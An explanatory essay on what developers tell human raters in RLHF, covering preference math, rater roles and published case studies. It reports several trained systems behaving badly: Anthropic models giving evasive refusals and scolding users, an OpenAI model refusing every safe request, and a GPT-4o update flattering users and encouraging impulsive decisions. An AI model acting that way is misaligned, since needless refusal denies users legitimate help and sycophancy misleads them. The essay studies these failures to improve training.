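# What developers should tell human raters about the system they are training

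## How ratings train a system, and what raters can be told

Human ratings are part of how companies train conversational AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies pay people to judge a system's answers, often by picking the better of two, and then adjust the system to give more answers like the ones people picked. The best-known way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Research papers call the people who judge the answers labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, and "rater" covers all three.

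Before raters start work, someone explains what counts as a good answer, and perhaps also what the system is, what it can't do and what the ratings are for. Everything a developer tells raters makes up their briefing. People who know different things about a system may well prefer different answers from it, and the developer trains the system on those preferences. So rewriting the briefing can change the product, even if nobody at the company realizes it.

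### From one choice to a trained system

Developers use ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that this is far easier than writing a good answer. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used such choices to train a chat system. The system is long out of date, but the paper covers every step, and the steps still help explain what raters do.

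In an invented example of a single task, a rater types a prompt asking when the pharmacy on Mill Road closes tonight. Two variants of the system each produce an answer. Answer A is "Nine o'clock." Answer B explains that the system can't look up today's hours and suggests phoning. The rater picks one using criteria that Meta has supplied, then marks how much better it is on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

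Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons, known as preference data, and used them to train a second model, the reward model. It starts as a copy of the chat system, except that engineers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training then pushes the number for each chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

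In the last step, the system produced a batch of answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the system further on the highest-scoring answer. Later rounds added a second algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which repeatedly adjusts the system towards higher scores. Raters supplied new comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy once the system's answers start to differ from those in the reward model's training data.

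Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the system directly on human choices between pairs of answers, making the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. This saves a step, but whatever shaped those choices still influences the system.

### What a change of mind does to the score

The formula that links choices to scores dates from 1952, when the statisticians Bradley and Terry published it. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture to accompany the textbook, describes it as the backbone of reward modelling:

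P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It is about 1.10 at 75%, zero at 50%, and about −0.41 at 40%.

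Training finds this gap automatically by minimizing a penalty. Each comparison adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gives A a probability p, and 60 raters in 100 chose A, the average penalty is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.6. Meta also required a wider gap where raters had marked one answer as much better, which changes the sizes of the gaps but not the principle. Real projects seldom have a hundred ratings of one pair, so the reward model pools what information it can from many similar pairs.

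In the pharmacy example, suppose 60 of 100 raters pick "Nine o'clock" because it answers the question. Training then rewards the system for giving a closing time. Now suppose the same raters are told that the system has no internet access, so "Nine o'clock" is probably a guess, and 20 of the 60 switch to the other answer. The share choosing "Nine o'clock" falls from 60% to 40%, the gap goes from 0.41 to −0.41, and training now rewards the system for admitting that it can't check. One sentence of briefing has reversed what the system learns from the same prompt, answers and raters. When raters are almost evenly split, a small shift in opinion is enough to cause such a reversal, but only experiments can show how far real briefings shift real raters.

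Raters who choose at random weaken the preference a system learns, but they can't reverse it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. Suppose that 75% of attentive raters prefer A and that a fifth of the workforce chooses at random. The overall share choosing A falls to 70%, and the gap shrinks from 1.10 to about 0.85. Raters who always picked the answer they thought worse could reverse the preference, but in this example they would have to make up more than half the workforce. A briefing, by contrast, reaches every rater at once and can move them all the same way.

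Meta's method trains on the top-scoring answer, so it matters a good deal whether the gap between two answers' scores crosses zero. Gaps of 0.41 and 1.10 select the same answer, and only a change of sign selects the other.

This presumably affects close pairs most, since few raters need to change their minds to change the result. The reward model also has the least information for ranking these pairs. Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model matched the rater's preference in 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where the rater had called one answer significantly better. Where the rater saw a negligible difference, the match rate was 54.7%, barely better than chance.

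Meta's project also allows a rough comparison of two rating standards within one company. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, because an answer explaining how to build a bomb could be helpful but unsafe, and it trained a reward model for each. On the helpfulness comparisons held back for testing, the helpfulness model agreed with raters 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The difference in guidelines doesn't explain the whole gap. The safety guidelines told raters to concentrate on hostile prompts, so the two models also trained on different questions, and Meta mixed in other companies' data. After the raters had finished, Meta applied the safety standard again by leaving out every case in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

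Lambert lists what a reward model combines into a single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the rater's culture, the interface, and any influence from how the comparison was framed. Developers can't tell from the choices alone whether raters would have held a preference anyway or got it from the briefing.

### What a briefing can contain

The sentence about internet access is an example of one of five kinds of information a developer might give raters. The pharmacy question can illustrate each kind.

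| Kind of information | What raters might hear |
|---|---|
| The standard for judging | An invented fact is a serious fault, worse than an unhelpful answer |
| The system's abilities and limits | The system has no internet access |
| The origin of each answer | A comes from the new version, B from a competitor |
| The use of the ratings | These choices will train the next version |
| The tests and checks | The company wants to lead a certain public ranking; one task in twenty has a known answer and measures the rater's care |

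Instructions give raters the standard for judging answers, and most of what developers call guidelines is of this kind. The rest of what raters can be told is system information, meaning facts about the system and the project around it. A developer can choose its standard, but it can't choose whether system information is true. Even true information isn't always worth telling raters. Knowing that the system can't go online helps a rater see what is wrong with answering "Nine o'clock" when a user asks when the pharmacy closes. If the rater is told that answer A comes from the new version, they learn nothing about the pharmacy's hours and may well guess which answer the company is hoping for.

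Giving raters one kind of information can also reveal another. A developer whose instructions include a warning about made-up opening hours has more or less told raters that the system can't look those hours up. A developer who decides to keep a fact from raters therefore has to check the instructions for hints of it.

### Who writes it, and how it reaches raters

Large developers mostly buy ratings from data vendors, which recruit and manage the raters. Lambert explains that the developer and vendor agree on the instructions after signing a contract, and that these are intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Outsiders normally never see them. In 2022 OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but it later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy.

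A smaller contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks narrowing down what they want, so the first raters are in effect working from draft instructions, and both sides expect to throw out more of the early data than the late data. The system may also change during the contract, so a list of its weaknesses that was right in week one can be wrong by week five.

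Project leads, who work below the laboratory and the vendor, decide what raters hear on a given day. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya, who received a standard for judging answers but, at least on her first project, very little information about the system. She took work with Mercor, one of the larger vendors, and joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of what made those answers ideal. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose system she was training or what the project was for. Her next job began with an introductory Zoom session 45 minutes after she signed the contract. In that job she judged chatbot conversations on criteria such as whether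 the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

The written guide, with its worked examples, is the part of a briefing that a laboratory is most likely to have checked. But the question at the top of the screen, the button labels and the number of steps on the scale also act as instructions, and raters see them on every task, even after they have forgotten the guide. Lambert describes an early eight-step scale with no midpoint, so raters must favor one response, and a five-step scale that allows a tie. Many of the raters who choose response A on the eight-step scale might have chosen a tie if they could. The effect of such small changes on people's choices is not well studied.

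The contractors Cox interviewed worked on OpenAI projects where people also ask one another for advice on Slack, for instance by posting a piece of work and asking whether an AI wrote it. This advice is in practice part of the briefing, since people act on it, but other workers write it and the laboratory may never read it. Two vendors could start from the same guide and end up with workforces that apply it differently. Touvron and colleagues noticed that the choice of vendor could make a marked difference to the resulting model's performance, but they were discussing answers that people had written for the system to copy, not comparisons, and they didn't try to separate the effect of the briefing from that of the people.

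### How much rating people still do in 2026

Developers can now get many preferences without asking people. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with g, a few lines of code can check the result. When code can't judge the responses, another AI model can compare them, a method called AI feedback. According to Lambert, many new teams use no human data because it is expensive and awkward to collect. Nobody outside the companies that build the leading systems knows the balance of human and AI preferences used to train them.

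Outsiders can see that the companies still pay people for this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors on Project Lily alone, rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies to real users, and that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review. According to an internal document that Cox obtained later that month, the workforce on some OpenAI projects exceeds ten thousand.

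*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a report in The Information based on financial documents, puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, which would be about $400 million from one vendor in six months.

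Headcounts are harder to trust. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that the company's network has more than five million experts. According to 凤凰网, Mercor says about 30,000 work in a given week, which is surely the better guide to how many people are reading a briefing at any one time.

This work includes more than rating, and the mix of tasks is changing. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for professional use. Progress had been faster in programming, where a computer can test whether the code runs. So developers began paying lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, and using those criteria as the test. Vendors are also building simulated workplaces that let a system practice a task and then show whether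 it succeeded. Some researchers expect these to replace human feedback in certain settings.

Specialists who write criteria need a briefing as much as raters who choose between two answers. They have to know what the criteria are for, and it helps to know what the system tends to get wrong. Their misunderstandings also do more harm, because a rater who misreads the guide spoils only their own comparisons, while a faulty criterion will keep being applied to answers that no person will read.

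## Deciding whose judgment the ratings should express

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I've drunk a bottle of wine a night for ten years. Have I wrecked my liver?" Answer A is blunt: "Quite possibly. Stop drinking tonight and get a blood test." Answer B reassures the user for three paragraphs and suggests seeing a doctor about cutting down. A rater could pick the answer the company would want, the one that is medically sounder, or the one they think a chatbot ought to give. These criteria may favor different answers, so if the company only asks "Which is better?" in its briefing, each rater has to guess which criterion to use.

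The philosophy paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three jobs that raters might be doing. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule any rater who gets it wrong. In the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, either about a fact (such as whether it is safe to stop drinking overnight) or about what a community thinks (such as whether most people would find answer A cruel), so it would be irrational for the designers to ignore them. In the authority model, raters represent the public, and their choice counts because of who they are, even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne likens them to a small legislature. This authority requires a random or representative group rather than a lone freelancer, and probably also a company that has agreed to accept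 the group's decisions.

The role affects most of the practical choices in a rating project. Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| What raters do | Whom to choose | A question that suits the role | How to check the work | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own choices, or with other raters | A simple majority usually will do |
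| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with one another | A simple majority usually will do |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Represent the public | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | Not by agreement | Majority rule is a starting point, but it needs a moral defence |

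Agreement among raters is a poor check in the last two rows because a divided public should produce divided ratings. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that preference data typically has no "true label" because people may legitimately prefer different answers.

### What each role needs to know

Coyne discusses how to word the question and suggests that a question for representatives might mention how the developer will use their answers, which is the closest Coyne comes to discussing disclosure. Coyne doesn't say what else each kind of rater should be told, so that is an inference from their roles.

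A rater extending the designers' judgment needs the designers' reasons and their hard cases. The instruction "Prefer direct answers" doesn't settle the wine question, because answer A is direct and possibly dangerous. A rater who knows that the company likes directness because users skip long answers, and who has seen a case where safety outweighed directness, can work out what the designers would choose. The rater also needs any fact the designers would take into account, such as the system's lack of internet access in the pharmacy example. Moving raters towards the designers' idea of a good answer isn't steering here, because that is the purpose of the ratings. But raters are better off not hearing that a designer hopes the new version will beat the old one, since that hope isn't an idea of what makes an answer good.

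Raters acting as witnesses need the facts but should not be told what the designers think. A doctor would probably see the problem with answer A, since someone dependent on alcohol can have seizures after stopping suddenly. A doctor who has heard that the company likes blunt answers might accept the answer anyway. Deferring to the company also loses the benefit of combining independent judgments. If three doctors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If all three defer to a company opinion that is itself right 70% of the time, their verdict is right only 70% of the time.

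Telling raters facts about the system can make their ratings less useful when the developer wants to know how a community would react. Ordinary users may not know that a chatbot can't look up opening hours, and a rater who does know no longer reacts as those users would.

To weigh the consequences of their decision, representatives need to know which system it affects, who uses that system, and whether the company will follow the result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a related difficulty. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Katya, the Mercor contractor, didn't know whose system she was training, so she couldn't have represented anyone, though she could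 have extended someone else's judgment if the guide was good enough.

### The rater's own opinion, or a rulebook

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labelling prescriptive when people apply one belief written down in guidelines, and descriptive when they give their own beliefs. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while someone studying what the public considers hateful needs descriptive ones. They complain that most dataset creators never choose between the two, and end up with labels that neither reflect one standard consistently nor record the range of opinion.

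In an experiment, 60 people in three groups of 20 all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the criteria question with only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9% for personal opinion, 93.7% with the guidelines and 72.5% with the short definition. The two lower figures are not far above chance, because people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about two thirds of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

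Asking people to apply a standard didn't improve agreement until they had the standard in detail. The group given a short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions. I'd be surprised if raters behaved very differently when asked to choose the more "helpful" answer and given one sentence on what helpful means. The high agreement under detailed guidelines is less likely to apply to them, because these labelers gave a yes or no to a short post, while choosing between two long answers means weighing several qualities at once. Agreement also shows only that people applied the guidelines the same way, which they could do even if the guidelines were bad.

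Prescriptive labelling matches extension quite well, and descriptive labelling matches evidence about a community's views. Neither matches evidence about facts. A doctor checking answer A isn't applying the company's beliefs, but if two doctors disagree about whether the advice is dangerous, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement isn't a diversity of opinion worth preserving. Descriptive labels also look the same whether the developer is running a poll or holding a vote, although a company can ignore a poll but not a vote. And a rulebook needn't express the designers' views, since a representative public body could write it. The older distinction between prescriptive and descriptive labelling helps a developer decide whether to invite raters' own opinions, but it doesn't settle why those opinions should count.

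### When raters don't share the designers' standard

The best-documented failure of extension comes from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 choices in which raters picked the best of four summaries. The researchers supplied the raters, who worked for the vendor Scale AI, with about 100 worked examples and short instructions to look for useful, accurate summaries that made sense on their own. The instructions didn't cover copying. The trained system copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news, yet raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

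One explanation is that raters followed the instructions. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying system accurate, against 8 of 30 from a system trained on human-written summaries. But copying is also quick to spot, so raters in a hurry may have used it as a shortcut. On Reddit posts, raters agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38% of the time. This is weak evidence that the raters had a standard of their own, because the researchers had checked only 100 tasks.

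The following year a largely overlapping team kept much closer contact with its raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how raters began with paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and some discussed points of disagreement with researchers on video calls. The researchers kept judging some comparisons themselves to measure their agreement with the raters, and they fired the weakest raters.

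Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time. That can't be set directly against the earlier 38%, because raters were choosing between two summaries instead of four and would have scored 50% by guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate and dividing by the most anyone could gain over it puts both projects on one scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Reddit summaries | Rater with researcher | Researcher with researcher |
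|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | 38%, or 0.17 | 61%, or 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two | 77%, or 0.54 | 73%, or 0.46 |

The comparison is rough because the summaries differed and the second team left out cases where either person had no preference. Still, researchers agreed with one another about equally in both projects, while raters' agreement rose from far below that level in the first project to about that level in the second.

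It's harder to say how much the better briefing improved the system. Training on ratings no longer increased copying in the larger model, where 46.0% of the word pairs in the summaries matched the source, compared with 48.9% without that training. In the smaller model, copying still rose from 49.0% to 53.3%. The team had also moved to larger models, collected ratings in batches, and started from a system already trained on human-written summaries. In the 2019 project, starting from such a system had cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news, with no change to the briefing.

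Developers have also used agreement with researchers to choose raters. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The raters they hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not been screened agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening didn't obviously produce a more uniform workforce. Stiennon and colleagues also didn't get a more accurate reward model when they left out raters with lower agreement.

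A more basic problem with using researchers' judgment as the standard is that researchers disagree with each other on about a quarter of comparisons. When the summarization researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. That's a good argument for giving raters reasons as well as verdicts, although colleagues can also persuade each other of the wrong answer.

Sometimes the raters are right. On news articles, they again preferred an article's first three sentences to a human-written summary. The researchers suspected an error, reviewed 20 of the most lopsided cases, and sided with the raters. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Flawed human-written summaries may also explain some of the 2019 ratings of news summaries that looked careless. When raters are meant to apply the designers'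 judgment, the designers are entitled to overrule them, but they should ask for the raters' reasons first.

### Projects that mix the roles

An obvious objection to Coyne is that real projects mix the roles, so the roles may be too tidy to be very useful. Ouyang and colleagues say they were training the system towards their own preferences as researchers. Yet they chose raters partly by asking them which cultural groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognize, which treats raters as witnesses. They asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs and defined each word, but a rater could still wonder whether the company's idea of harm should override their own. In a 2022 project that Coyne discusses, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases.

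Coyne accepts some mixtures. A jury, for example, has authority partly because it is randomly chosen and partly because it tends to get the facts right. Designers may also want only the medically correct answer, and then the best way to extend their judgment is to hire people who know medicine. But a company can't coherently present its raters as the voice of the public after removing the ones who disagreed with it. Doing so also makes the company look less responsible for the system's behavior than it is.

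For the rest, Coyne recommends splitting the task by dimension and giving each dimension its own raters, question and checks. For the wine question, the company can decide the tone, so raters can apply its house style. Clinicians who haven't heard what the company prefers should judge whether "stop drinking tonight" is safe. A representative group might judge whether a chatbot should give this sort of personal medical advice at all, though that is an extrapolation from Coyne's own example for the public, which is whether a system should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Separate ratings could then show that Answer A wins on tone but loses on safety, which a single overall choice would have hidden.

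The developer still has to decide how much tone counts against safety, and has to pay for several sets of ratings. Coyne replies that a single overall rating contains the same weighting but hides it, and that the developer can ask which of the three roles should set it. I find the first point convincing, but the second mostly replaces the choice of a weighting with the choice of who sets it. For the wine question, the practical answer is for someone at the company to write a rule that safety comes first.

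Splitting the task also doesn't help if raters have no opinion to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot from whatever cues they see. In two RLHF datasets, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Missing opinions are a bigger problem for polls and votes than for extension, where the designers' standard can supply the answer. A developer that wants to claim its ratings express the public's view should at least check that raters give the same answer when asked the same question again.

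## Writing the standard raters apply

Once a developer knows whose judgment it wants, someone has to turn that judgment into instructions for raters. Training then favors whatever kinds of answers rate highest under those instructions, including some the writer may never have considered. Anthropic had this problem in 2022 with the word "harmless".

### When refusing was the safest answer

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two sets of ratings Anthropic collected. For the first, raters asked an AI system for help with whatever they liked and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the second, they tried to goad the system into saying something harmful, a practice called red teaming, and picked the more harmful answer. Training then treated the less harmful answer as the better one. Apart from warning that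 "lying isn't helpful", Anthropic mostly let the raters decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

Many of the early systems that Anthropic trained this way gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers' explanation is that a system can do very well on hostile prompts by replying with something like "I can't answer that", which a rater will hardly ever pick as the more harmful answer. Replying this way is also easy to learn, since the system only has to recognize a harmful request, while being helpful takes many different skills.

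The researchers would have preferred a system that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. Their ratings could hardly teach this, because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer. Conversations got worse as they went on, and after the first exchange the data gave little idea of what a good reply would look like. In early versions of the experiment, the researchers had asked raters to choose the less harmful answer. Raters sometimes found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding its absence, which often led to errors in the data.

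Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's raters had been rewarding evasive answers. They thought this was mainly because raters had been asked to choose the more harmless answer, with no mention of evasiveness, and they gave the red-teaming question as another possible cause. For the tests that compared their new systems, they added an instruction to choose the more thoughtful and open answer over the more evasive one when both were about equally harmless.

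The tests produced Elo scores, as in chess. A system gains points when raters prefer its answers, and a 100-point lead means raters prefer it about 64% of the time. In the earlier paper, a system trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored far above a helpful-only system on harmlessness. Under the new rule, the gap was much smaller. The helpful and harmless system's harmlessness score even fell in the later stages of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was growing more evasive because its training still used the old ratings, while raters in the new tests marked evasion down.

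Nobody can tell how much of the change came from the new rule. Anthropic had hired its earlier raters through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, but raters from the vendor Surge AI did the new tests. The language models that the researchers started from had also improved. Giving half of the new raters the old instruction would have isolated the rule's effect. The rule is still a plausible cause, since penalizing evasion should raise the helpful-only system's scores and lower the other system's, and the scores did move that way.

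To train a less evasive system, Bai and colleagues replaced human ratings of harm with ratings from an AI model, which judged answers against 16 short written principles. The resulting system was almost never evasive. But when training went on too long, it learned another easy way to score well, which was to scold users and add lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and thought this helped.

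### Which quality comes first

Anthropic's new rule put harmlessness first and used openness to break ties. Any standard that mentions more than one quality needs to rank them, and if the developer doesn't supply a ranking, raters will make up their own.

OpenAI told raters judging InstructGPT's answers for training to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. The researchers explained that doing this in training would have meant deciding when the system should refuse a request, a problem they left for later.

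So OpenAI tested the system against a standard that its training hadn't used. With the wine question, a rater who puts helpfulness first could easily prefer the blunt answer, because it deals with the question and gives the user something to do. A rater who puts harmlessness first, and knows the danger of stopping suddenly, would choose the gentler one. Training on the first rater's choices leads the system to give answers that the second will mark down. A developer may have good reasons to test for something it didn't train for, but it should do so on purpose. The InstructGPT results can't show how much harm the mismatch did, because the researchers didn't train a second system using the evaluation's order of priorities.

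The evaluation instructions usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But raters were to prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and didn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters were to mark down the one more likely to hurt the user, or record a tie if they couldn't tell which that was.

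Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for the company's customers, has a much simpler rule, which is that raters rank answers on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". Taken literally, the smallest advantage in helpfulness outweighs any amount of error or harm. The table compares three rules on the wine question and on an invented request for a packing list for Lisbon. One answer to the Lisbon request is complete but gets the average temperature wrong by two degrees, and the other is correct but lists only three items.

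| Rule | Wine question | Packing list |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first, with no exceptions | Blunt answer | Complete list |
| Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with no exceptions | Gentler answer | Three items |
| InstructGPT's evaluation rule | Gentler answer | Complete list |

Only the rule with exceptions gives the sensible result both times. In practice, few raters would follow either strict order to the letter, and different raters would make different exceptions. Mercor's template asks raters to explain any trade-off in writing, so the developer can at least learn which exceptions they make and turn the good ones into rules. Published specifications of how a system should behave face the same difficulty. OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority because broad goals can't settle conflicts between instructions.

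### What the instructions leave out

Raters fill gaps in their instructions from their own experience. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI project in which raters ranked possible responses to users who brought up self-harm. Some raters favored responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries.

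A second gap in OpenAI's instructions did much more damage, although the raters knew the safety policy well and had been judging similar prompts for months. OpenAI didn't tell them how often the answers they collected for a perfectly safe request should include a needless refusal. For each prompt, the raters had the system generate four answers and scored each one from 1 to 7 using a detailed guide. If the system ought to refuse a request, a perfect refusal scored 7, a long-winded one scored less, and an answer with forbidden content scored 1. OpenAI also asked raters to make the four scores as varied as they could, and for a safe request they could do this by including a needless refusal and giving it a low score.

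Only about a third of the safe requests came with a refusal among the answers to be rated. Refusals with high scores therefore outnumbered refusals with low scores by three to one, and the reward model came to rate needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. When OpenAI trained a system with it, the system refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. This could have happened even if raters had judged every answer correctly, because the answers they were given included too few refusals of safe requests.

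OpenAI's researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. They then compared a system trained on the repaired ratings with one trained only on helpfulness ratings and one trained with the method in the paper's title. In that method, an AI model checks each answer against a series of narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticizes the user, and a formula turns the results into a reward. Researchers who knew the policy judged the answers without knowing which system had written them.

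| Training | Safe requests refused | Answers with forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings and repaired human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% |
| Helpfulness ratings and yes-or-no safety rules | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The test was fairly small, with 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal. It also doesn't show that human raters would do better with yes-or-no questions, because the new method changed both who judged and how they judged. Mu and colleagues noticed that AI models are more accurate on one narrow question than on a whole policy. The same may well be true of people, and a rater's answers to narrow questions would at least show the developer which part of the standard the rater had misunderstood.

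People who know a standard don't always apply the part that matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), experienced in-house experts, rather than paid raters, had talked to the model before its release. They knew OpenAI's specification for its models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and OpenAI had no separate test for it. Users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it.

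"Wasn't explicitly flagged" could mean that nobody told the testers to look for sycophancy, or that the testers didn't report any. In either case, a specific question might have helped. A tester who has to answer "Does the system agree with the user more than the facts justify?" has to say more than that something feels off.

OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It thinks this probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. These users get no instructions on how to rate, so a thumbs-up might mean that the answer was correct, quick, or nice to hear, and the developer can't tell which.

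### The same words on a different screen

A developer can change what raters choose without changing the definitions. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples and could reread them at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five screen layouts.

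| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

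People applied both labels least often when the two questions shared a screen. That layout takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect most projects use it. When people went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, they applied each label less often in the second round than others did in the first, perhaps because they were tired.

The researchers trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested them on tweets outside the training data. Depending on the layout, balanced accuracy (the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The layout therefore affected the trained models too, but modestly. The classifiers' hate-speech predictions also agreed with each other more than the majority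 labels from the five layouts did, with scores of 0.75 to 0.84 against 0.48 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difference among the labels came from having different people in each group, and training seems to have reduced some of that difference.

This experiment covered yes-or-no labels for tweets, and nobody has shown that layout has the same effect on comparisons of AI answers. If layout shifted those comparisons by 6.7 percentage points, as it did the hate-speech labels, it would change many close preferences but few clear ones, because it would reverse the majority only where the leading answer had less than 56.7% of the vote.

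The closest test on AI answers comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. In their study, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data in two ways. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and at another time they saw the pair together and chose the first answer, the second or neither. The researchers deliberately asked about "quality" without defining it.

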